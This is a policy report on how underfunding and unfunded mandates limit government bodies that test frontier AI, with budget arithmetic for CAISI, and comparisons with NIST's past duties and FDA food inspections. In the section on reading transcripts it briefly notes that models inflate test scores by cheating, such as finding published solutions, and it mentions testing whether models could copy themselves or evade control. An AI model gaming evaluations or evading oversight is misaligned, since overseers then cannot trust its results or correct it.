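# How unfunded mandates and staffing limits shape government capacity to evaluate AI

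## Unfunded mandates and the public bodies that test frontier AI

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them and run most of the safety tests on them. Since 2023, several governments have set up small public bodies to run their own tests, mainly to learn whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon.

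In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests frontier AI. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The government expects it to assess the world's most capable models, American and foreign, search the foreign ones for backdoors, help write technical standards and represent the country abroad. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the full yearly cost of one technical specialist in government at about $350,000. At that rate, $10 million pays for 28 specialists, before any spending on computing power or outside expertise. A temporary loan from another federal fund raised the fiscal 2026 total to about $15 million, enough for perhaps 14 more.

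### What an unfunded mandate is

In American law, an unfunded mandate is a duty that the federal government places on states, cities or tribes without paying for it. For example, a town may have to test its drinking water to a federal standard at its own expense. After years of complaints about such mandates, Congress passed the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995. The act still allows them, but it requires the Congressional Budget Office to estimate a bill's cost to state, local and tribal governments if that cost exceeds a threshold (originally $50 million a year, rising with inflation). Any member can object to a bill that exceeds the threshold without providing the money, though a majority can vote the objection down.

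None of this protects a federal agency from its own government. Here, "unfunded mandate" has a broader meaning that covers any duty given to a public body with too little money or staff, or none, to carry it out. Underfunding is more common than a complete lack of funding, and harder to spot because the agency exists, employs good people and publishes something.

Congress can easily create unfunded mandates because it authorizes programmes and funds them in separate steps. An authorization permits a programme, defines its duties and may name a sum. Only an appropriation provides the money, usually for one year at a time. Different committees write the two kinds of bill, and the appropriators do not have to match the sum in the authorization. The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to commit more than Congress has appropriated, so an agency that receives too little money must do less of the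 work, even though the statute still requires all of it.

A president can give agencies new duties without going to Congress. President Trump did so in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, "subject to the availability of appropriations". Within weeks, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the order relies on existing appropriations, which leaves it unclear who pays for new work such as a clearinghouse for software flaws. The Treasury was to lead the clearinghouse but had not specifically requested money for it.

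Much of CAISI's workload comes from the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. As IFP observes, the plan recommends that agencies act but does not require them to. CAISI can therefore leave one of those tasks undone without breaking the law, and outsiders cannot cite a statute to demand that Congress fund the work.

### The American, British and European bodies

The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and shifted its focus towards national security risks and foreign models. Its name changed again in autumn 2026, after President Trump signed an order, announced in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replacing the term "artificial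 intelligence" in federal usage. The body's home page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. CAISI here refers to the body in every period.

CAISI can only ask developers for access to their models. NIST describes its agreements with developers as voluntary, and Executive Order 14409 expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance under its testing provisions. The federal government does have other powers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic, one of the leading developers, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. But the government still has no general right to examine models through CAISI before their release.

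The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to a note on the institute's *Fourth progress report*, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025. The institute describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its website still named that department at the end of November 2026, when its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The reporting line may nonetheless have changed, since the department for digital, culture, media and sport co-issued the government's October announcement on AI risks.

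UK AISI is not a regulator, and it too depends on developers' consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say its operating model relies on developers' goodwill and has been under threat. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee list the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the British framework. Ministers may be moving to close this gap. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the government tabled a new clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October that would let it inspect AI companies and test their platforms, wherever they are based.

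The EU AI Office, which the European Commission set up in early 2024 within its directorate for digital policy, has a different legal basis. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to compel compliance. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists its powers: to demand documents (Article 91), to evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), to order corrective measures (Article 93) and to impose fines (Article 101). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

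Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model when the provider's documents have not settled whether it complies, or when there is a systemic risk to investigate. It does not require a routine test before every release. The AI Office began by requesting information from providers, and sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the unit that would carry out the evaluations when these powers took effect.

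### How a government tests a model

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Testers and developers first agree on which version the testers will get, whether they may see the model's written reasoning, and who may read the results. Ideally, testers also get a version without its usual refusals, because a refusal hides ability. The main constraint at this stage is time before release. Executive Order 14409 envisages access for "up to 30 days" before a developer shares the model with other trusted partners, so a developer could offer four days and stay within the limit. The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify the risks, and that a major developer may decline to take part. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finalized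 the voluntary framework in August and had not released it a month later, which has made it hard for outsiders to judge the terms. Access can also require diplomacy. When a British minister confirmed in October that UK AISI was testing the latest models, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) noted that this followed work with the developers and with the US government.

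Staff then choose a threat to test for, since they cannot test for everything. CAISI covers only what NIST calls "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The AI Security Institute also studies whether models behave as intended, whether they could copy themselves or evade control, and how they might influence people's views. At this stage, staff are short of knowledge about what attackers can already do and where they get stuck. A question about making a pathogen is worth asking only if it concerns a step that holds people back, and the specialists who know those steps tend to work in weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies, under secrecy rules. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations and has to rely on the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies for the expertise it lacks.

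Next, evaluators have to turn the threat into tasks that a grader can score. This is fairly straightforward for hacking, where engineers can build a mock network with flaws in it and see whether the model reaches a protected file. Chemistry and biology are harder because no one wants the model to demonstrate success in a real laboratory, so test-writers rely on expert questions and partial steps. IFP estimates that developing evaluations and standards would cost a fully equipped CAISI $24.6 million a year, more than any other line of work in its estimate. Outside organizations can build some of the tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, built a chemistry benchmark called DualChem with CAISI. IFP also expects that a test can run for many years before it needs major updates.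 That looks optimistic, because a test stops distinguishing between models once the best of them answer nearly everything correctly, and its questions lose their value if they leak into the next model's training data.

Classified tests also require secure rooms and staff with security clearances. The president gave most of the responsibility for the cyber benchmark to the National Security Agency, the signals intelligence service, which has both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outside check on errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory, because they already have secure facilities and technical staff.

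Once evaluators have a test, they still need to get the model to show its full ability through prompts, tools and repeated attempts, a process called elicitation. IFP stresses that performance increasingly depends on scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it run programs, keep notes and correct itself, and that finding the best set-up takes experiment. Repeated attempts matter just as much, because an attacker may need only one success. If a model solves a hard hacking task once in twenty tries on average, a tester who runs it once will almost always record a failure. Ten independent tries give a 40% chance of seeing at least one success, and fifty give 92% but use fifty times as much computing power as a single run.

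Elicitation requires engineers, computing power and time, and a shortage of any of them makes the model look weaker than it is. Similarly, in tests of safeguards, a half-hearted attack makes the defences look stronger than they are. The two best-documented bodies differ widely in their resources. The AI Security Institute reports priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, while IFP's model budget for CAISI sets computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads.

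A score doesn't show how the model got it, so someone has to read the transcripts, the record of what the model wrote and did during the test. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of reasoning to see whether a model solved a problem by brute force or failed because the question was faulty. Models also inflate their scores by cheating, for instance by finding a published solution instead of working one out, and NIST has published a post about this on CAISI's research blog. Software can flag suspicious passages, but a person who knows the subject has to judge them. Reading transcripts may be the easiest work to skip when a deadline is close, since the score is available without it.

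A score of 60% means little until evaluators know what a trained human would get, or what last year's model got. On a test of 50 tasks, chance alone also gives that score a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The most important measure for weapons risks is uplift, the extra success that people have with the model compared with similar people who lack it. To measure uplift, evaluators must recruit two groups of volunteers, give one of them the model and observe both, sometimes for weeks. Suitable volunteers and time are both scarce, especially in a 30-day window. NIST is taking public comments on a draft guide to the subject until 22 February 2027. Comparing a new model with an older one takes far less work, because testers need only run the same tasks again, but it doesn't show whether the new model is dangerous, only whether it does better on those tasks.

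Last, the evaluators report their findings. In Britain these go to the developers, who use them to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. A report that arrives after release can still inform ministers, but it is too late to change what the public first receives. Evaluators may also choose whether to publish, and by November 2026 CAISI had stopped making its reports public. ABC News contrasts CAISI with the US road safety agency, which crashes cars, shares the data with the public and prescribes national standards. Writing a report takes few resources, but time to act on it is scarce, as are senior officials with enough standing to sign a conclusion that somebody powerful will dislike.

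### Competence, coverage and independence

Three measures help show what a shortage has damaged. Competence is whether a body can test well, including the quality of its tasks, elicitation and reading of transcripts. Coverage is how many models and risks it tests, and how often. Independence is whether it can report an unwelcome result, to a developer or to its own government, and still have access and a budget the following year.

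These should be considered separately because an agency short of money usually protects one at the expense of another. It can assign all its specialists to hacking and test that very well, but leave biology unexamined. It can run a quick standard test on every new model, but miss what a determined user would find. Or it can borrow engineers and computing power from developers, which may improve both the quality and the number of its tests but leaves it dependent on the companies whose products it judges. The EU AI Office has legal power to get access without relying on a developer's goodwill, but with 36 people it can follow only a limited number of models.

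### What older agencies can and cannot teach

The AI bodies are about three years old and have little history to learn from. Food inspectors and aviation regulators have been working for decades, and their record is good evidence about how agencies and their staff behave under strain. Like the AI bodies, they are technical agencies that depend on yearly budgets, face industries with more money and more engineers, and oversee products whose faults the public cannot see. Auditors and accident investigators have examined their work in detail, so it is possible to find out which duties they dropped when money ran short and what happened afterwards.

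They are much weaker evidence about timing. An aircraft maker spends years getting a design certified and then builds it for decades, and a food plant may run the same line for years. An inspector who falls behind can catch up because the design or production line is still in use. According to NIST, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days later. An agency that needs three months for a thorough evaluation would have finished testing GLM-5.2 after GLM-5.3 was already out.

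The law also differs. An airline cannot carry passengers in an aircraft type that no regulator has certified, and an American slaughterhouse cannot operate without federal or state inspection. Delays cost these companies money, so they have a reason to want the agency properly staffed. A developer with no obligation to CAISI can release its model on schedule even if the testers haven't finished. The older agencies also work to agreed limits, such as the load a wing must bear. For AI, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists missing definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds first among its ten gaps.

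The AI bodies have one advantage over agencies that depend on meat inspectors. Once a test exists as software, they can run it again on the next model, or in another country, for little more than the cost of computing. The AI Security Institute lets others use and build on Inspect, its testing software, for free, and the British and American bodies have run joint tests. A small agency that shares tools this way can cover more models than its headcount suggests, as long as it still has people to read the results.

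## How taskings outgrew the budget at the US standards agency

New duties reach NIST much faster than the money to carry them out. An executive order binds the agency from the day the president signs it. A budget request goes from NIST to the Commerce Department, then to the White House budget office, then to Congress, where the House and the Senate each write their own version. According to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), in June 2026 NIST was spending its 2026 money, waiting for Congress to settle the 2027 budget, and about to argue for its share of the 2028 budget. A duty assigned that month came too late for the 2027 request, which the president had sent to Congress in the spring. Unless Congress stepped in, the first dedicated money would come in October 2027, sixteen months later.

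In the meantime, an agency can move staff from other work, borrow money or people from elsewhere in government, or drop some of its work. NIST had tried all of these before anyone asked it to test AI.

### Voting machines

After the disputed presidential count in Florida in 2000, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act of 2002. The act created the Election Assistance Commission and a committee, chaired by NIST's director, to recommend technical standards for voting machines. The committee had nine months from its appointment to do so. NIST had to give the committee technical support and assess the private laboratories that would test the machines.

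The act authorized up to $10 million a year for the commission, but Congress appropriated about $1.2 million for fiscal 2004. NIST had no dedicated money for the voting work and took a budget cut the same year. Early in 2004 it announced that it would stop all work under the act. It resumed later that year, and for fiscal 2005 Congress gave it $2.8 million through the commission's budget. The committee delivered its recommendations in May 2005, and the commission adopted them in December.

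By then most of the buying was under way. The states had until the start of 2006 to meet the act's requirements, and Congress had given them about $3 billion, so many bought machines built to the older 2002 standards. NIST's $2.8 million was less than a thousandth of that. With more money in 2003, the new standards might have been ready before the states bought machines, though the delay was also partly due to the commission, whose first members took office only in December 2003.

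### The vulnerability database

NIST has run the National Vulnerability Database since 2005. Each reported software flaw gets a number in a public catalogue. NIST then "enriches" the entry by adding a severity score and details of the affected products, as Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* explains. Companies and government departments use the enriched entries to decide what to patch first.

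NIST's duty to analyze published software flaws stayed the same while the number of flaws grew. Researchers and vendors published around 29,000 in 2023 and 40,000 in 2024, and NIST doesn't control how many they find. In February 2024 it sharply cut back its analysis. It blamed the growth in software and a change in support from other agencies, which is a common risk of relying on outside help. According to The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective*, the backlog rose from 13,000 entries that month to more than 27,000 by the end of 2025, an average increase of about 600 a month.

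Staffing barely changed in the NIST budget programme that covers cybersecurity and communications networks. According to NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the programme had 283 full-time equivalents (FTE, one person's full working year) in fiscal 2025 and expected 294 in 2026, while its budget stayed at $135.2 million. For 2027, the administration proposes to cut $4.5 million from the cybersecurity part.

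Money explains only some of this. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) concluded that NIST's management had neither resolved the backlog nor kept pace with new reports. Smith (2026), in *Commerce OIG Calls for Changes to NIST Vulnerability Database Management*, writes that the auditors found gaps in planning, processing and coordination. A larger budget would have paid for more analysts, but NIST would still have needed to anticipate the growth and change how they worked.

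In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to add its own analysis to every entry in the National Vulnerability Database and began to prioritize flaws that attackers are already exploiting, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software it classes as critical. Other entries stay in the database without the extra analysis unless NIST finds time for them. This is a sensible way to ration, but a hospital or small manufacturer whose software falls outside those groups has to do the analysis itself or buy it. The inspector general told NIST to draw up a plan, and in June ITIF's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for Growing Cyber Risks* (2026) recommended that the agency use it to improve coordination with other agencies, modernize the database's infrastructure and regain the trust of security professionals.

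### The buildings

A shortage can also come from problems that no order or statute mentions, such as failing buildings. *Technical Assessment of the Capital Facility Needs of the National Institute of Standards and Technology*, published in 2023 by a committee of the National Academies, which advise the government on science, described leaks, power failures and laboratories that could not hold a steady temperature. It reported estimates that staff lost between 10% and 40% of their productivity to such problems. A 10% loss across the 2,281 full-time-equivalent staff in NIST's research account would equal the work of about 228 full-time employees.

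The committee recommended $420 million to $550 million a year for at least twelve years. Gates and Szakal report $128 million for maintenance and repair in fiscal 2026 and a request for $87.8 million in 2027, which the House committee matched. Of that request, $53.8 million is for annual operating costs and $34 million is for repairs, including $4 million for roofs and exterior walls and $5.5 million for emergencies. In 2026, Congress also put $257.9 million through NIST's construction account for outside projects that members had chosen, about twice what it gave NIST for its own buildings.

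Most AI testing needs only a desk, a network connection and rented computing power, so a leaking metrology laboratory does not delay it. Some testing also needs secure rooms and computers, which an agency with this repair bill will struggle to build.

### AI duties since 2023

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines on generative AI, secure software development and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It also told NIST to start work on benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. The order provided no funding. Congress finished the 2024 budget on 9 March 2024, almost halfway through the 270 days, allowing up to $10 million for the new AI institute but cutting NIST's total funding by about a tenth.

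NIST still published its main guidelines on time, in July 2024. Agencies can usually find a few people to write a document, but testing capacity takes longer to build. The institute published its first evaluation of a frontier model only that November. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended those instructions but left the institute in place.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave CAISI a longer list of tasks. IFP sorts them into four groups: bringing expertise into government, developing evaluations and standards, monitoring and testing models, and sharing the findings with industry and other countries. Each group includes several jobs that could each occupy a team. The evaluation work, for example, includes working out how to find a backdoor in a foreign model, which IFP calls an open research problem. The monitoring work includes following how other countries adopt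 AI and helping to set up a centre through which banks and utilities would warn one another of AI-enabled attacks.

More taskings arrived in 2026. The June executive order set up the voluntary testing framework, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI is expected to play a "crucial" role in the resulting standards. On 25 June the House Science Committee approved a bill to write CAISI into law. In the same sitting, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), it approved several bills that would give NIST more work: guidelines on making federal data usable for training, a pilot scheme for documenting models, standards for tracing the origin of digital content, better measurement of data centres' energy and water use, and a voluntary programme to track flaws in AI systems. None of these bills is law yet. The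 last would give NIST a second catalogue of flaws to maintain while it is still clearing the backlog in the first.

### The $10 million, $11 million and $15 million budgets

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because they count different things. The $10 million figure is a ceiling. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, Congress approved "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI work in January 2026, of which "up to" $10 million is for CAISI. Congress set the same ceiling in 2024, before the Action Plan and the turn towards foreign models.

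The $11 million is NIST's own baseline for the 2027 request. NIST does not explain the extra $1 million over $10 million. Its 1.7% inflation adjustment for the AI programme would account for only about $170,000. The rest may be a share of other AI spending that NIST counts as CAISI's.

IFP arrives at $15 million by including $5 million a year from a $10 million loan that covers fiscal 2025 and 2026. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to computer systems across the federal government. The real split may be less even. NIST's accounts show a transfer of $4.3 million "for IT modernization" in 2025 from the General Services Administration, which runs the fund, and no such transfer in 2026. The loan also predates the Action Plan, and its terms cover a narrower job, mainly tools and practices for testing models and adopting them safely in government.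 It does not recur, so anyone hired with it will need other funding when it runs out. The choice of baseline also explains why some writers put CAISI's budget at a sixth of its British counterpart's and others at an eighth.

The 2027 budget submission would add $16.05 million to the $11 million, for a total of $27 million, but Gates and Szakal's slides list $28 million. The slides appear to measure the increase from the $56 million that Congress enacted for all NIST's AI work in 2026, while the submission first adjusts that sum for inflation. If so, the $28 million for CAISI includes the inflation adjustment for the whole AI programme, and $27 million is the better figure.

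### What Congress has done about 2027

The administration wants CAISI to grow. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told lawmakers in January 2026 that the center would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. CAISI's $16 million was the only programme increase in the NIST request, which would cut the agency from $1.85 billion to $854 million.

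Congress has been more generous to NIST overall, but not to its laboratories. The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026) records that the committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28. The bill would give NIST $1.3 billion. The laboratories would get $725 million of that, which the committee's Democrats say is $119 million below the 2026 level. A further $275 million would go to projects in members' home areas.

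Appropriators have set a limit of $20 million for CAISI, according to Transformer, and that limit has also shaped the bill that would write CAISI into law. That bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, authorizes $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, the figure in a wider AI bill he had drafted with Representative Lori Trahan, but then withdrew the amendment. Transformer's sources attribute the withdrawal to a House rule that stops a bill from authorizing more than the appropriators' ceiling. Obernolte said publicly that nobody yet knew the right amount, and the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, promised to work on it. Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire.

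Even if the act passes, appropriators could provide less than the authorized $20 million. That sum would also stay flat for six years. If the cost of an employee rises by 3% a year, $20 million will pay for about 14% fewer people in 2032 than in 2027.

The Senate Appropriations Committee did not publish its draft until 12 November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year (McKenzie 2026, *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, from the committee's Republicans, puts NIST at $1.1 billion and gives no separate figure for CAISI. The two chambers still have to agree on a text, and a stopgap law keeps agencies running until 11 December. On 19 November, the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* described the sums as unsettled. That month the administration was also pressing Congress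 for $50.1 billion to modernize air traffic control, so negotiators are unlikely to spend much time on an extra $16 million for CAISI.

Stopgap laws generally hold spending at the previous year's rate and bar new programmes. CAISI therefore entered December with roughly its 2026 budget and without the second year's loan money. Seventeen months after the Action Plan, Congress had yet to pass a budget that raised CAISI's ceiling. The delay also leaves NIST less of the year to fill the new posts in its request. NIST assumed that these posts would be vacant for a quarter of the fiscal year on average, and by 11 December ten weeks will have passed before it can start hiring.

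### What the work would cost

IFP has published the most detailed estimate of what CAISI's duties require, costing two versions of the agency. A limited CAISI, at $26 million a year, would run basic tests on new American and foreign models for the most serious risks and write baseline standards. It would leave out many secondary tasks, such as joint research with the defence research agency DARPA and standards for responding to AI incidents. A full CAISI, at $84 million, would do everything in the plan. The administration has requested $27 million, which is close to the cost of the limited version, but CAISI still has the full list of duties.

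The estimate rests on the cost of one employee. IFP begins with a salary of $195,200, the top of the main federal pay scale in Washington in 2025. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and the agency's internal running costs, a ratio it took from NIST's 2025 budget. It then adds 10% for other overheads. On that base it adds another 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for computing:

- $195,200 × 1.8 = $351,360
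- $351,360 × 1.10 = $386,496
- $386,496 × 1.18 = about $456,000

Dividing each proposed budget by $456,000 shows how many people it would support, with their share of the contracts and computing included.

| Yearly budget | Where the figure comes from | People supported |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Ceiling for fiscal 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, plus half the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | AI Security and Innovation Act | 44 |
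| $26 million | IFP's limited version | 57 |
| $28 million | Gates and Szakal's figure for the 2027 request | 61 |
| $84 million | IFP's full version | 184 |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | 219 |

CAISI's 22 staff, some of whom are managers and administrators, have to cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, foreign models, standards and international work. With four or five people on each subject, one resignation can remove most of CAISI's expertise in it.

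NIST's own budget request is a useful check on IFP's estimate because budget officials prepared it for a different purpose. NIST asks for $16.05 million and 34 positions, or about $472,000 per position, which is within 4% of the figure from IFP's method. However, NIST expects to pay people less and buy in more. Its new staff would earn $145,500 on average, a quarter less than IFP assumes, and pay and benefits account for only $5.1 million of the request. Much of the rest would go to research contracts, outside services, equipment and communications. Pay and benefits would rise to about $6.8 million in the second year, when all 34 people would be in post for the full year. If Congress holds the total steady, the extra $1.7 million would have to come out of contracts and equipment.

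The result is sensitive to the assumed salary. Using NIST's average salary in IFP's formula lowers the cost to $340,000 per person, so $10 million would support 29 people. But CAISI would have to find experienced AI engineers willing to work for that average salary, and IFP warns that a flat rate understates the cost of senior technical staff and overstates that of administrators.

The published rates also produce a total $5 million to $10 million below IFP's $84 million. The four groups of tasks cost $52 million. Adding support staff at IFP's ratios (one for every six to ten technical staff), then overheads, contracts and computing, brings the total to between $74 million and $79 million. Leadership and other posts presumably make up the difference. IFP favours a larger CAISI and based its staffing partly on conversations with evaluation organizations, which have reason to think the work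 needs plenty of people. Still, the discrepancy is small compared with the gap between $84 million and what CAISI has.

Two of IFP's assumptions matter more than that. The first is that the tests will stay useful long enough for the engineers who build them to move on to running them. If they don't, development costs never fall and CAISI has to hire other people to run the tests. The second is that computing costs only 8% of the base. In a $10 million budget, that comes to about $680,000, enough to rent 31 advanced AI chips all year at an assumed $2.50 an hour each. The full version's $5.7 million would rent about 260.

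Whether that is enough depends on where the model runs during the test. Testers who send questions to a developer's own servers need few chips, especially if the developer waives its charges. Other tests require the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which the holder must protect from foreign intelligence services. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a sealed facility for these tests and cites an estimate that they would need 128 to 512 chips. It estimates that an enlarged CAISI with 80 to 150 technical staff would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up.

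That comes to between $840,000 and just over $1 million a year for each technical employee, about twice the figure from IFP's method. Part of the difference arises because FAS counts only technical staff and so divides the cost among fewer people. Securing the building and computers probably accounts for much of the rest. IFP's $84 million looks about right for an agency that tests models on developers' systems and leaves secret work to other departments, but it is too low for an agency that holds the weights itself.

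According to NIST's submission, CAISI would aim to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029 with the budget increase, compared with four and five without it. Eight is a modest number, given that Z.ai alone would release about six models a year at its summer 2026 pace. The target is also out of date. Transformer reports that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments in June 2026, weeks after asking Congress for money to publish more of them.

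### Whether NIST could pay for it itself

NIST and the Commerce Department may already have some of the money CAISI needs. IFP wants Congress to provide more, but it points out that NIST's main research account holds about $1.1 billion, that roughly 70% of it is flexible and that the agency's leaders have wide discretion over it. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory already does AI work that overlaps with CAISI's. The Commerce Department also has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year, and other agencies can pay CAISI to run tests for them. On this view, CAISI is short of money because NIST and the department have chosen to spend it on other things.

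The budget figures partly support this. NIST's laboratories received $844 million in 2026, excluding congressional earmarks. Raising CAISI's funding from $10 million to the limited version's $26 million would take 1.9% of that. Raising it to $84 million would take 8.8%, more than the whole of NIST's AI programme.

The law is a bigger obstacle to moving money to CAISI than the amount involved. Congress attached conditions to the 2026 budget because it distrusted the administration's plans for the science agencies. Federal Budget IQ reports that agencies may reallocate resources only as the act allows, and that they need the appropriations committees' approval before cutting any programme listed in the accompanying report. CAISI's "up to $10 million" appears in that report, so a large transfer would probably need the committees' consent both to take money from another programme and to give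 it to CAISI. The committees might well agree, since CAISI has support in both parties, but NIST's director cannot order the transfer alone.

Staff are harder to reassign than money. A physicist who calibrates instruments cannot take over a test of hacking ability, and closing a laboratory does not free its budget at once, because the agency still has to finish contracts and pay salaries. The department's one-off fund can buy computers or pay for a first year, but it cannot support permanent staff. IFP describes selling testing to other agencies and using staff loans as stopgaps that would not pay for even the limited version.

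The 2027 request would reallocate money within NIST. CAISI would gain $16 million, while the biotechnology programme would lose $20.4 million, or 35% of its base, and cybersecurity would lose $4.5 million, although CAISI needs expertise in both subjects for its tests. The basic measurement work that industry relies on for calibration would lose $52.9 million. Most of these cuts serve the administration's wider aim of a smaller budget, since CAISI's increase could use only a fraction of the money, but they would leave NIST with less laboratory funding to reallocate later.

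A transfer of about $16 million is therefore realistic if the committees agree. It would pay for the limited version and could reach CAISI sooner than a new appropriation. To reach $84 million the same way, NIST would have to take another $58 million from laboratories whose funding the House already plans to cut by $119 million.

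## What a food safety agency leaves undone when inspectors are short

NIST's leaders can usually choose which duties to neglect because few of those duties have numerical targets. By contrast, a statute sets how often the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees nearly 80% of the American food supply, must inspect each domestic food plant. Congress set that schedule and kept it in force, but raised the FDA's budget by much less than the inspections would cost. The agency missed the schedule every year from 2018 to 2023, and the inspections it skipped were not a random sample.

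### The 2011 law and its funding

Outbreaks from contaminated spinach, peanut butter and eggs pushed Congress to rewrite food safety law. *Food Safety in the 111th Congress* (Johnson, Lister and colleagues, 2010), a Congressional Research Service report, compared the House and Senate bills. The House bill would have required inspections at least every 6 to 12 months for high-risk plants and every 18 months to three years for lower-risk manufacturers. The Senate bill gave the FDA five years to inspect every high-risk plant for the first time and three years for each later inspection. For other facilities, it allowed seven years and then five. The House bill would also have charged each facility $500 a year, while the Senate bill had no facility fee.

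The Congressional Budget Office expected the House bill to require $2.2 billion in extra FDA spending over five years and to raise $1.4 billion in fees. It expected the Senate bill to require half as much spending, $1.1 billion, but to raise only about a sixth as much in fees, $241 million. The Consumer Federation of America complained in its *CFA Statement on Manager's Package for FDA Food Safety Modernization Act* (2010) that senators had reduced inspections to make the bill look cheaper. The FDA Food Safety Modernization Act, which became law in January 2011, adopted the Senate's inspection schedule. It also required the FDA to inspect at least 600 foreign facilities in the first year and to double the number in each of the next five, which comes to 19,200 a year from 2016 onward.

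Congress then provided about half the money. *FY2016 Appropriations* (Johnson, 2016) shows that increases for the act had added $162 million to the FDA's yearly budget by 2015. Because each increase recurs in later years, the extra money came to about $540 million over five years, against the $1.1 billion projected. The shortfall was worse for the years ahead, because the FDA had said it needed $400 million to $450 million a year above its 2012 budget, and by 2015 it had $63 million of that. The act also authorized at least 5,000 food staff by 2014, when the FDA had 3,650.

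### What the auditors counted

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, analyzed the FDA's inspection records for fiscal 2018 to 2023, interviewed officials and observed one inspection. GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, published in January 2025, shows that the agency missed 7% of the high-risk plants due for a visit in 2019. That share rose to 49% in 2021, during the pandemic, and the backlog grew. In 2023, 22,414 facilities were due. Inspectors completed 7,590 inspections and did not visit 11,343 facilities. They visited the other 3,481 but could not inspect them, for instance because the plant was not operating that day or had gone out of business, and the FDA counts those visits towards its target.

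The FDA did not inspect 26% of high-risk food plants in the three years to 2023, or 34% of other plants in five years. Even with a sixth year to allow for the pandemic, it left 21% of the other plants uninspected. These figures come from *FDA Food Safety Inspections of Domestic Food Facilities* (2025), by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department. The report covers only plants that operated continuously through a whole inspection cycle, so closures do not explain the missed inspections.

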